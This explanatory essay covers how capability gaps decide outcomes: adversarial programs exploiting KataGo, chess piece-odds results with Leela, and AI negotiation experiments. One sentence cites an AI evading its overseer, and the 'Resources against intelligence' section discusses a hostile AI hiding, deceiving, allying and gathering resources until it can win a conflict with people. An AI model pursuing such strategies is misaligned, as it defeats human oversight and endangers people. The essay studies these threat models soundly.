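Repetition helps the weaker player when one win is enough. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent has about a 9% chance of winning each game. The chance of losing ten games in a row is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, so this player has about a 61% chance of winning at least one.

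| Rating gap | Favourite wins a single game | Favourite wins a best-of-nine match | Underdog wins at least one of ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 67% | over 99% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 99% |
| 200 | 76% | 96% | 94% |
| 400 | 91% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 800 | 99% | over 99.9% | 9% |

A 400-point favourite is almost certain to win a ten-game match but will probably lose at least one of the games. Repetition therefore helps whichever side needs only one success, such as a burglar facing a guard or an AI system trying to evade its overseer. If that side is also the stronger one, its advantage grows very quickly. A 64% chance of success on one attempt becomes an 87% chance of at least one success in two.

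These figures assume that the games are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. If two programs always play the same moves from the same starting position, all ten games have the same result, so the underdog's chance of at least one win stays at 9% and the 64% favourite's chance of winning the match stays at 64%.

Partial dependence has a milder effect in the same direction. Suppose the underdog has prepared a surprise opening that works against only one opponent in five. The underdog's chance of winning each game is 45% against that opponent and zero against the other four. The average is still 9% per game, but the chance of winning at least one of ten games against a single randomly chosen opponent is only 20%, compared with 61% if the games were independent.

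A weaker player who learns a way to win can use it again. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, studied the games of a program that had found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on a popular Go server (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The bot didn't change between games, so the weakness remained. An opponent that also learned would have been much harder to beat this way.

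### Cycles and the spinning top

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent non-transitive results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of such cycles. Most games that people play seriously have some cycles as well as real differences in strength.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) arrange all possible ways of playing a game by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each level represents the number of cycles there, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They propose that real-world games then resemble a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. There are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everyone, but at middling strength there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. If they are right, upsets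 due to style should be most common among middling players and rare among the best.

Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. In a game like Go, players can make many moves before either is certain to win or lose, and they could use those moves to exchange messages. A strategy could identify itself in its opening moves, read its opponent's identity, look up the pair in a table, and then win or lose on purpose according to the table. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. If each player can send *n* bits this way, the game has a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number). This means a cycle of at least 47 strategies for noughts and crosses and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for Go.

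No sensible person would play like this, so the proof shows little about how often cycles affect real games. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also studied nine games played by computer strategies of varying strength and found the predicted shape in all of them.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the idea on people using more than a billion online chess games, mostly from Lichess. They built a table of results from the players' ratings and the outcomes, then counted three-way cycles at each level of strength. They also sorted strategies into layers, where a large layer means that many strategies of similar strength counter one another. Both measures were low for very weak and very strong players and highest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most Lichess users are.

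Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles make it hard for players to improve beyond this range. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, since two peaks at the same rating could have separate causes. Cycles don't seem to make ordinary predictions much worse. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo ratings still predict real game results well, even though those results violate the assumptions behind the ratings.

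### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't find

Ordinary opponents don't usually look for one particular player's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses every game to someone who always plays paper. Results against the random opponent would never reveal this weakness.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their poker benchmark has this limitation. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it punishes mistakes but not predictable habits. They suspect that language models are far easier to exploit than their scores suggest. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, for example, it raised again only with its very best hands. An opponent who knew this could fold all but strong hands to that second raise.

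Researchers can measure such weaknesses by training a new agent solely to beat the one they are testing. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* applies this test to agents for a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That figure comes from a single training run for each agent, so the exact gap is uncertain.

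### The weak programs that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on KataGo, a Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo's strength depends on how many positions, or "visits", it examines before each move. The researchers estimate that it becomes stronger than any human at around 100 visits, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the world's top player.

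They trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used its own neural network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could therefore run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they didn't use the network's internal values. Because an untrained program would have lost every game, they first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more visits.

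The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing it. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained the same way against the corrected version, found a much deeper weakness. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

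At 4,096 visits, this adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. Searching ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results form a cycle, in which a novice on the research team beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

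No set of ratings can describe these results. Published comparisons with older programs suggest that a 17-kyu player is at least 2,000 points below a top professional, and KataGo is stronger than any professional. With a 2,000-point gap, the weaker side should win about one game in 100,000. Yet the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points ahead. KataGo's rating came from games against opponents that play roughly normal Go, and those games hardly ever tested how it handles rings.

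The result is also hard to reconcile with the spinning-top hypothesis, which suggests that cycles should be rare among very strong players. In the strictest version, strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. Members of a cycle must therefore share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice. The hypothesis could still hold if KataGo is far from perfect play, where cycles should become rare, but then beating every human would not be enough to show that a player is close to perfect.

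Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that top professionals can hardly ever beat. Pelrine used the same method by hand to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

### How far the defences worked

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. By mid-2023, the adversary was winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

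Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

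| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

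All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring. The exception, which beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, got it to give away two stones for nothing and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. People can easily see that the different rings are the same trick, but what KataGo learned from one didn't reliably carry over to the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, although its training had used less than 5% as much compute as the defended program's. Defending against an attack that doesn't change also takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

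They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet the positions that expose its weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this idea in another two-player game. Agents trained with such methods were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained without them, but an opponent trained specifically to beat them still won more than half its games against every agent.

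### Upsets at small and large gaps

At small gaps, chance produces plenty of upsets, and in a game like poker even a difference in skill may take thousands of hands to show. When one win is enough, a weaker player can overcome somewhat larger gaps by trying repeatedly, but the number of attempts needed grows about tenfold with every 400 Elo points. For an even chance of at least one win, a player needs about 8 independent games when trailing by 400 points, 70 when trailing by 800 and 70,000 when trailing by 2,000. Specialised training can overturn even a 2,000-point gap, as it did for the Go adversary, provided the stronger player has a weakness that its usual opponents never find and that it can't correct between games.

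## How much material advantage offsets a gap in skill

A weaker player can win with a big enough head start, even without knowing of a hidden flaw in the opponent. In chess, the usual head start is a piece handicap, or odds, in which the stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the first move. Odds games were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played chess for money. They also served as an early rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed an extra rook to compete with a master.

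### Turning a piece into rating points

The value of a handicap in rating points is the stronger player's rating minus the break-even point, which is the rating at which an opponent given the handicap scores 50%. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster rated about 2400, has played many games against students in which he started without one of his knights. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes his estimate that the break-even point in these games is about 1800, which makes the knight worth about 600 points.

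If the games don't come out even, the Elo formula can be used to estimate the opponent rating at which they would. A score of 71% is odds of 2.4 to 1, or a lead of about 155 points. A program that plays without a rook and scores 71% against opponents averaging 2166 would therefore break even against opponents rated about 2321. Chess players call this number a performance rating.

Subtracting ratings is unreliable for chess programs because their ratings come mostly from games against one another. The break-even point is more reliable, since it comes directly from games against people.

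### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, a blogger and casual player, estimated their own rating at about 1100 on FIDE's scale and played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, at various odds. titotal puts Stockfish at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | Games | titotal's approximate win rate |
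|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 10 | 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | 50% |
| Rook | 14% | about 50 | 2% |

The leads are calculated from the textbook values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, which add up to 39 for a full side. titotal also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all badly.

An even score with two extra bishops means the bishops made up the whole gap of about 2,450 rating points. Likewise, the queen was worth about 2,800. titotal's figure for the rook works out at 1,650, though a 2% score implies nearer 1,770. These numbers are very uncertain, although the order of the three handicaps is better established. Four games are too few to distinguish a 50% player from a 25% or 75% one, and the starting gap combines a converted online rating with a rating from a list of computer programs.

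titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the material count starts at 39 to 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, it becomes 27 to 18, and a 30% lead has grown to 50%. Fewer pieces also leave the stronger player with fewer ways to set a trap. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the same advice from the other side of the board: it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

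The extra rook helped far less than two extra bishops, although their textbook values differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, so titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish without an advantage. Stockfish had usually won back most of the material before the rook could do anything. The one win came from a lucky opening in which titotal traded most of the pieces and reached a simple endgame two pawns ahead.

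### Programs that play for human mistakes

Stockfish evaluates a move by what happens after the best reply. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against best play, so this method does little to favor a trap that most people would fall into. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the alternative, which is to exploit the opponent's habits, even though a stronger player could punish the attempt.

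Leela Chess Zero is a free program modelled on AlphaZero. Since late 2023, volunteers on the chess website Lichess have run versions of it that start with pieces missing and try to induce mistakes by human opponents. These versions retreat to avoid exchanging pieces, even when this makes their position objectively worse, and they steer games into pawn formations that few people have studied.

The volunteers started with a setting called contempt, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced. Leela's neural network predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss from each position, and contempt adjusts these predictions for the difference in strength between the players. If the user specifies that the opponent is, say, 400 points weaker, Leela plays more sharply (Sadler, *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*). Contempt worked less well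 with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as though its missing bishops were still on the board.

In 2024, the volunteers began training networks specifically for odds games. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* and another developer's account, they have a strong existing network play between 100,000 and 500,000 games, always with a piece missing, against networks trained to imitate human players. Because the two sides never swap colours, the new network learns to predict strong play for one colour and human play for the other. When Leela looks ahead, the opponent's likely replies therefore include human mistakes.

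This created a new problem. Leela's search examines one position at a time, following the network's predictions at first but gradually concentrating on the replies that turn out best for the side making them. A longer search therefore makes the simulated opponent play more like Leela, so Leela's traps score worse.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by treating the two players differently:

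1. When it is Leela's turn in the imagined game, the search works as usual.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search also works as usual until it has examined a small, fixed number of continuations from that position.
3. The program records what share of those continuations began with each reply.
4. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those same shares, however good or bad they turn out to be.

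Suppose the chess engine Leela can set a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and otherwise leaves Leela with an expected score of 10%. A quiet move has an expected score of 30%. If the opponent fell for the trap in 60% of the early continuations, its value under search-contempt is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10%, or 64%, so Leela sets it. The ordinary search shifts almost entirely to the correct reply, so the trap's value falls towards 10% and Leela plays the quiet move.

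Joshi compared the two methods against a fixed opponent, with Leela playing without its queen:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The volunteers adopted search-contempt in February 2025, and according to Joshi the odds programs gained about 150 rating points against people online. But because the method assumes the opponent will make errors, a program using it can miss a good reply and blunder, so a later version uses part of each search to check the opponent's replies in the ordinary way.

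### Results against masters and grandmasters

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the most careful test of rook odds, in which 19 strong players faced Leela at a Jerusalem club on 29 November 2025. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, a classical time limit, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing in one room ruled out cheating.

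Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives a performance rating of 2321, just above the 2300 level associated with the FIDE Master title. In the 17 games against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. The same calculation gives only about 2210 for the other 14 games. The Leela team attributes the difference to draws. Leela's settings suit an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repeating moves, which weaker players accept and stronger players decline.

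Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match a strong program's. Every player who beat Leela scored at least 97%, and some players who scored 90% to 92% lost. Most losses came from complicated tactics that a master could usually find given enough time. The five winners simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the game.

The team estimates that the break-even rating in classical chess is about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The rook figure is plausible, but with 31 games the margin of error is more than 100 points either way. Also, 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. There is less evidence for the knight figure. Leela won both its knight-odds games in Jerusalem, one of them against the top-rated player, an International Master rated 2463. But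 in a classical knight-odds match in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat it by two wins to one, with five draws, according to Kaufman in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

Leela does much better in fast games. At 3+2 (three minutes per player plus two seconds per move), it scored 75% without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two, scored half a point in nine games against Leela without a knight. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 to Leela without a knight and 9.5–4.5 to Leela without a rook, and drew a match of even faster games against Leela without a queen.

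Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. After Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents, Kaufman relaxed the time limit from 3+0 to 3+1. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, eventually won 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. The next-best result at that speed was 25–32, by an International Master. Kaufman then announced a second prize for beating Leela at 3+0 when it plays without either of its knights, which requires an overall lead and at least ten wins.

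| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Caruana | 3+2 | 94% |
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 88% |
| Knight | Benjamin | classical | 44% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the top 50 | 3+2 | 75% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 68% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 90+30 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3+1 | 41% |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 for bullet on Lichess | 1+0 | 81% |

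The last row covers 446 games. Lichess bullet ratings are much higher than FIDE ratings, but the players in this row are still among the fastest strong players in the world. In the same forum discussion with Blass, Kaufman wrote that even the best players need two minutes instead of one, or an extra second per move, to win more games than they lose against Leela without its queen.

### Thinking time, opponent modelling and raw strength

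Leela's results depend on its general playing strength, its model of human mistakes and how long its opponent has to think. The effect of thinking time is the easiest to isolate, because Leela moves quickly at every time limit and extra time helps only the human. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives early estimates for knight odds, from before the special training. Leela performed at about 2630 on FIDE's scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet games, with one minute plus one second per move, it won 178, drew two and lost none.

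The gap between blitz and classical chess is much larger in the rook-odds results. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and 2321 in classical games in Jerusalem, so the team concludes that people play about 600 points better against it with classical time. This probably overstates the effect of time, because the blitz opponents were much stronger and Leela tends to get a higher performance rating against stronger players. The difference is about 490 points when the Jerusalem figure includes only titled players, which is close to the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess.

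More time can therefore substitute for extra material. Before Nakamura's rook-odds match, Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura and Leela would be evenly matched at knight odds with a time limit of 10+5, or at rook odds with 3+2. Nakamura's heavy defeat at rook odds suggests that Kaufman underestimated the program. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that blitz results prove little because people short of time overlook simple things. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as someone rated 2200 at 30+10, and that Leela's performance rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. On that view, blitz results still show how Leela performs against a grandmaster playing far below full strength.

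Joshi's comparison isolates the effect of search-contempt, one part of opponent modelling, because the program, the handicap and the number of positions searched are the same. At 800 positions per move, search-contempt raised the win rate from 35% to 58%. If these are expected scores, the gain is about 160 rating points, close to the 150 that Joshi reports against people.

The full effect of playing for human mistakes is probably much larger. The Leela team put its queen-odds performance at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit, even before search-contempt. titotal, whose rapid rating on Lichess was 1600, scored 90% in ten games against Stockfish without its queen, perhaps with more time to think. By the Elo formula, titotal should score at most 9% against Leela at the same odds. Those scores are nearly 800 rating points apart, which is too large a gap for luck to explain, even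 with only ten games.

Results at knight odds also improved with the special training, though against different opponents. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, another top program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three matches against grandmasters. In March 2024, Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara with a contempt setting but no special network. That autumn, with the new network, it won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move.

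More raw strength can even hurt the side that starts with fewer pieces. Joshi found that Leela's ordinary search did worse in such games at 20,000 positions per move than at 800, although the longer search makes it stronger with equal pieces. The volunteers had to limit its search to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. With search-contempt, each increase in search length helped. Searching longer helps a program that is behind if it looks for the opponent's likely mistakes, but can hurt if it looks for the opponent's best replies.

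The Benjamin match provides some evidence in the other direction. After the first three games, Kaufman raised Leela's limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, and Leela won the remaining games overall, even though it did not yet have search-contempt. Kaufman allows that this may have been a coincidence, because five games is a very small sample.

### Whether a piece is worth a fixed number of points

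A piece is worth more rating points to strong players than to weak ones, according to Kaufman's estimates in the passage that titotal quotes:

| Player giving a knight | Break-even opponent | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| Far stronger than a master | about 2400 | about 1,000 |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | another eight-year-old | about 50 |

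Kaufman's explanation is that weak players often lose pieces by accident. An extra knight at the start makes little difference if both sides will later blunder several pieces. A master seldom gives the knight back, so only a much stronger opponent can overcome the disadvantage. These are Kaufman's impressions as an experienced teacher, not results from a controlled set of games.

In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze tested how much material offsets a gap in skill by having versions of the chess engine Stockfish 11 play each other. The versions combined 20 search depths with 21 sets of starting pieces, one complete and 20 with pieces missing. Each of the 420 versions played every other version 18 times, from randomised starting positions so that memorised openings wouldn't matter. Hintze fitted ratings to the results and converted them to a familiar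 scale by playing the versions with all their pieces against Stockfish's preset levels, which run from 1400 to 2800.

Hintze agrees with Kaufman that a piece's value depends on the player's strength, but finds a different pattern. With pieces missing, the weakest versions lost the most rating points, those of middling strength lost the fewest, and the strongest lost somewhat more than the middling ones. Hintze suggests that strong versions can often still draw when behind, which limits the damage to their ratings.

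Part of the disagreement probably arises because weak programs and weak humans make different mistakes. Even a version of Stockfish that looks only one or two moves ahead finds the capture of an undefended piece, which human beginners often miss. A shallow program may therefore make better use of extra material than a person with the same rating, so the handicap would matter more among weak programs. The opponents also differ, since Kaufman compares a strong player with a much weaker one, while Hintze counted only pairings within 400 points of each other when fitting the ratings.

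Hintze's numbers are also less reliable at the extremes. The fitted ratings originally ran from about −2500 to 5000, so they needed a further adjustment to look like human ratings. Hintze calls the results a well-informed hypothesis and warns that no program plays like a person. Kaufman's pattern is more believable for games between people, especially at the lower end.

The two agree better on how the pieces compare with one another. Hintze was surprised that losing a bishop and a pawn hurt more than losing a rook, since the textbook values are 4 for the bishop and pawn together and 5 for the rook. This follows from Kaufman's values for the starting position, where the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. A bishop and a pawn then total 4.5, more than a rook. The textbook values suit endgames, where rooks have room to move, which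 could also explain titotal's trouble with the extra rook.

Even for Leela alone, the rating value of material varies. The Leela team once estimated that each extra point of material is worth about 70 rating points. In classical games, however, it estimates that Leela breaks even against 2600-rated players when giving up one knight, and suspects that the figure is near 2000 for two knights against established adults. That is a difference of 200 rating points for each point of material. The two-knight figure is little more than a guess, because Leela played only five such games in Jerusalem, three of them against underrated juniors, and its performance rating was 1743. Still, it makes sense that material is worth more in classical games, because people with more time can make better use of each extra piece. Playing White is worth about 100 rating points in odds games, more than in ordinary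 chess.

### Handicap stones in Go

Go has a finer system of handicaps. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game begins, and amateur ranks are spaced so that each rank of difference calls for about one stone. The number of Elo points in a rank varies with the level of play, so the number of Elo points a stone offsets varies too.

KataGo's main developer thinks KataGo could give the very best professionals a handicap of about two stones in games at tournament speed, as long as they didn't use the ring attack or a similar trick. Against weaker professionals, or in very fast games, the handicap might be three or four stones. Other players have suggested three or four even against the best professionals. These are informed impressions, not match results. If KataGo is more than 600 rating points above the top human player, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated for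 one setting, a two-stone handicap would be worth at least 300 points per stone at that level.

KataGo's training prepares it slightly for handicap games. In some of its practice games, one side searches up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with more search learns to seek positions where a shorter search goes wrong. Such positions also tend to trouble weaker people, but KataGo learns nothing about specifically human habits this way. Its developer therefore expects strong human players to do better than KataGo when giving more than six stones to much weaker opponents, even though KataGo would beat those strong players in an even game.

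### Resources against intelligence

titotal played the Stockfish games to test an argument about conflict between people and a more capable AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity in such a conflict to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. Miles argued that there was little point in discussing the details, because the amateur would lose anyway. titotal's answer is that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be far more intelligent than they are but still depend on them for electricity and computers, with the world's armed forces against it. In titotal's view, any task becomes impossible at some level of disadvantage, whatever the player's intelligence. A less intelligent AI that people can control might therefore help them defeat a more intelligent one.

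Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. Its developers tune it for games with equal pieces, and it does not adapt its play to exploit an amateur's weaknesses. Leela's results have largely proved them right. Kaufman estimates that a person needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against Leela when it plays without its queen, and that an 1100-rated player would have very little chance. titotal's figures therefore greatly understate how much material a stronger player can do without.

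They don't refute titotal's broader claim, because even Leela loses when the handicap is large enough. Improvements to the program have greatly increased the handicap it can overcome, but one reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. That left Leela a queen, two rooks and its pawns, and the reader won by exchanging pieces and then checking each of Leela's few remaining moves for danger.

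Critics also object that chess leaves out most of what would matter in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, and neither can recruit allies or invent new pieces. titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal, technology and a wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side. Critics add that an AI with few resources would have little reason to start an open fight, because it could hide, make alliances and gather resources until it was no longer behind. titotal's scenario depends on people catching the AI early, and detecting deception is partly a contest of intelligence.

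Speed matters more outside chess because chess players take turns. A program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for a reply, whereas an AI in the real world could act many times before people responded. Leela's results suggest how much this could matter. People play several hundred rating points worse against it in three-minute games than in 90-minute games, even though they still get every turn.

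Other features of the real world help the side with more resources. Cleverness is of little use against some physical threats, such as titotal's example of a missile heading for the building that houses the AI's computers. Real events are also much less predictable than chess, and uncertainty tends to help the less skilled side in a single contest, much as luck does in a short poker match. An AI may be unable to repeat the contest until its advantage shows.

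Neither side of the dispute can say what the real-world equivalent of a queen would be. titotal doesn't claim that a 30% lead in people or weapons would be enough, and points out that generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. People might also get much less out of their resources than the amount would suggest. By Kaufman's estimates, an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a master and about 50 to an eight-year-old, because only the master knows how to keep it and use it. People have centuries of experience at chess but none at fighting an AI more capable than themselves.

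## What a stronger negotiator gains in bargaining

A deal normally leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, whereas a chess game usually has a winner and a loser. Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above $30 and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between benefits both of them. The total gain available to the two sides, called the surplus, is $40. They share it equally at a price of $50, while at $60 the seller gets $30 and the buyer gets $10.

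A capable negotiator can increase the surplus, for example by finding a deal that a weaker one would miss, which may benefit both sides. It can also claim a larger share of the surplus, which helps only its own side. Researchers call haggling over a fixed surplus *distributive* bargaining, and bargaining with room for joint gains *integrative* bargaining. *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998) points out that most real negotiations have elements of both.

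### Capability and the size of the surplus

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a bargaining problem in which creating the surplus and dividing it are mathematically separate. A shop and a supplier negotiate a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The profits are

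shop's profit = 60 × expected sales − T

supplier's profit = T − 30 × q

When the two are added, *T* cancels out, so the quantity determines the size of the surplus and the payment only divides it. If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates a surplus of about $2,160, while an order of 60 units creates only about $1,795.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into three tiers of capability. In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and were told in their prompts that profits would lose value with every round of delay.

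| Tier | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Deals in which one side lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (such as GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (such as GPT-5-mini) | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline (such as GPT-4o-mini) | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The more capable models created more surplus, but the top two tiers differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Most of the baseline tier's shortfall came from two older models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6% of the possible surplus and Qwen2.5-14B 89.8%, while the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured 98.7%. The two older models also accounted for nearly all the loss-making deals, although every agent had instructions to refuse them.

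Flagship models found better quantities partly by exchanging more offers, and their lead disappeared when Liang and Xu deducted a penalty for delay, which they treat as a stress test. The penalty is somewhat artificial because a round between AI agents takes seconds, so the figures without it are probably the better guide for most purchases.

### Anthropic's office market

In this first experiment, the shop and the supplier always had equally capable agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals on the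 company's Slack without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, people with attractive goods were no more likely to have the better agent. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

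In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average across all four markets was between five and six deals per person. But each item could be sold only once, so some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku, and the difference doesn't show that Opus created more trade overall.

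Anthropic measured the effect on prices by comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice.

| Change of agent | Effect on price | Share of the $12 median price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku | $2.68 higher | 22% |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku | $2.45 lower | 20% |

The average price was $20.05, higher than the median, and the effects are 13% and 12% of that average. They may be a considerably larger share of the surplus. For example, if a seller would accept as little as $8 for a $12 item and the buyer would pay up to $16, the surplus is $8, and $2.68 is a third of it.

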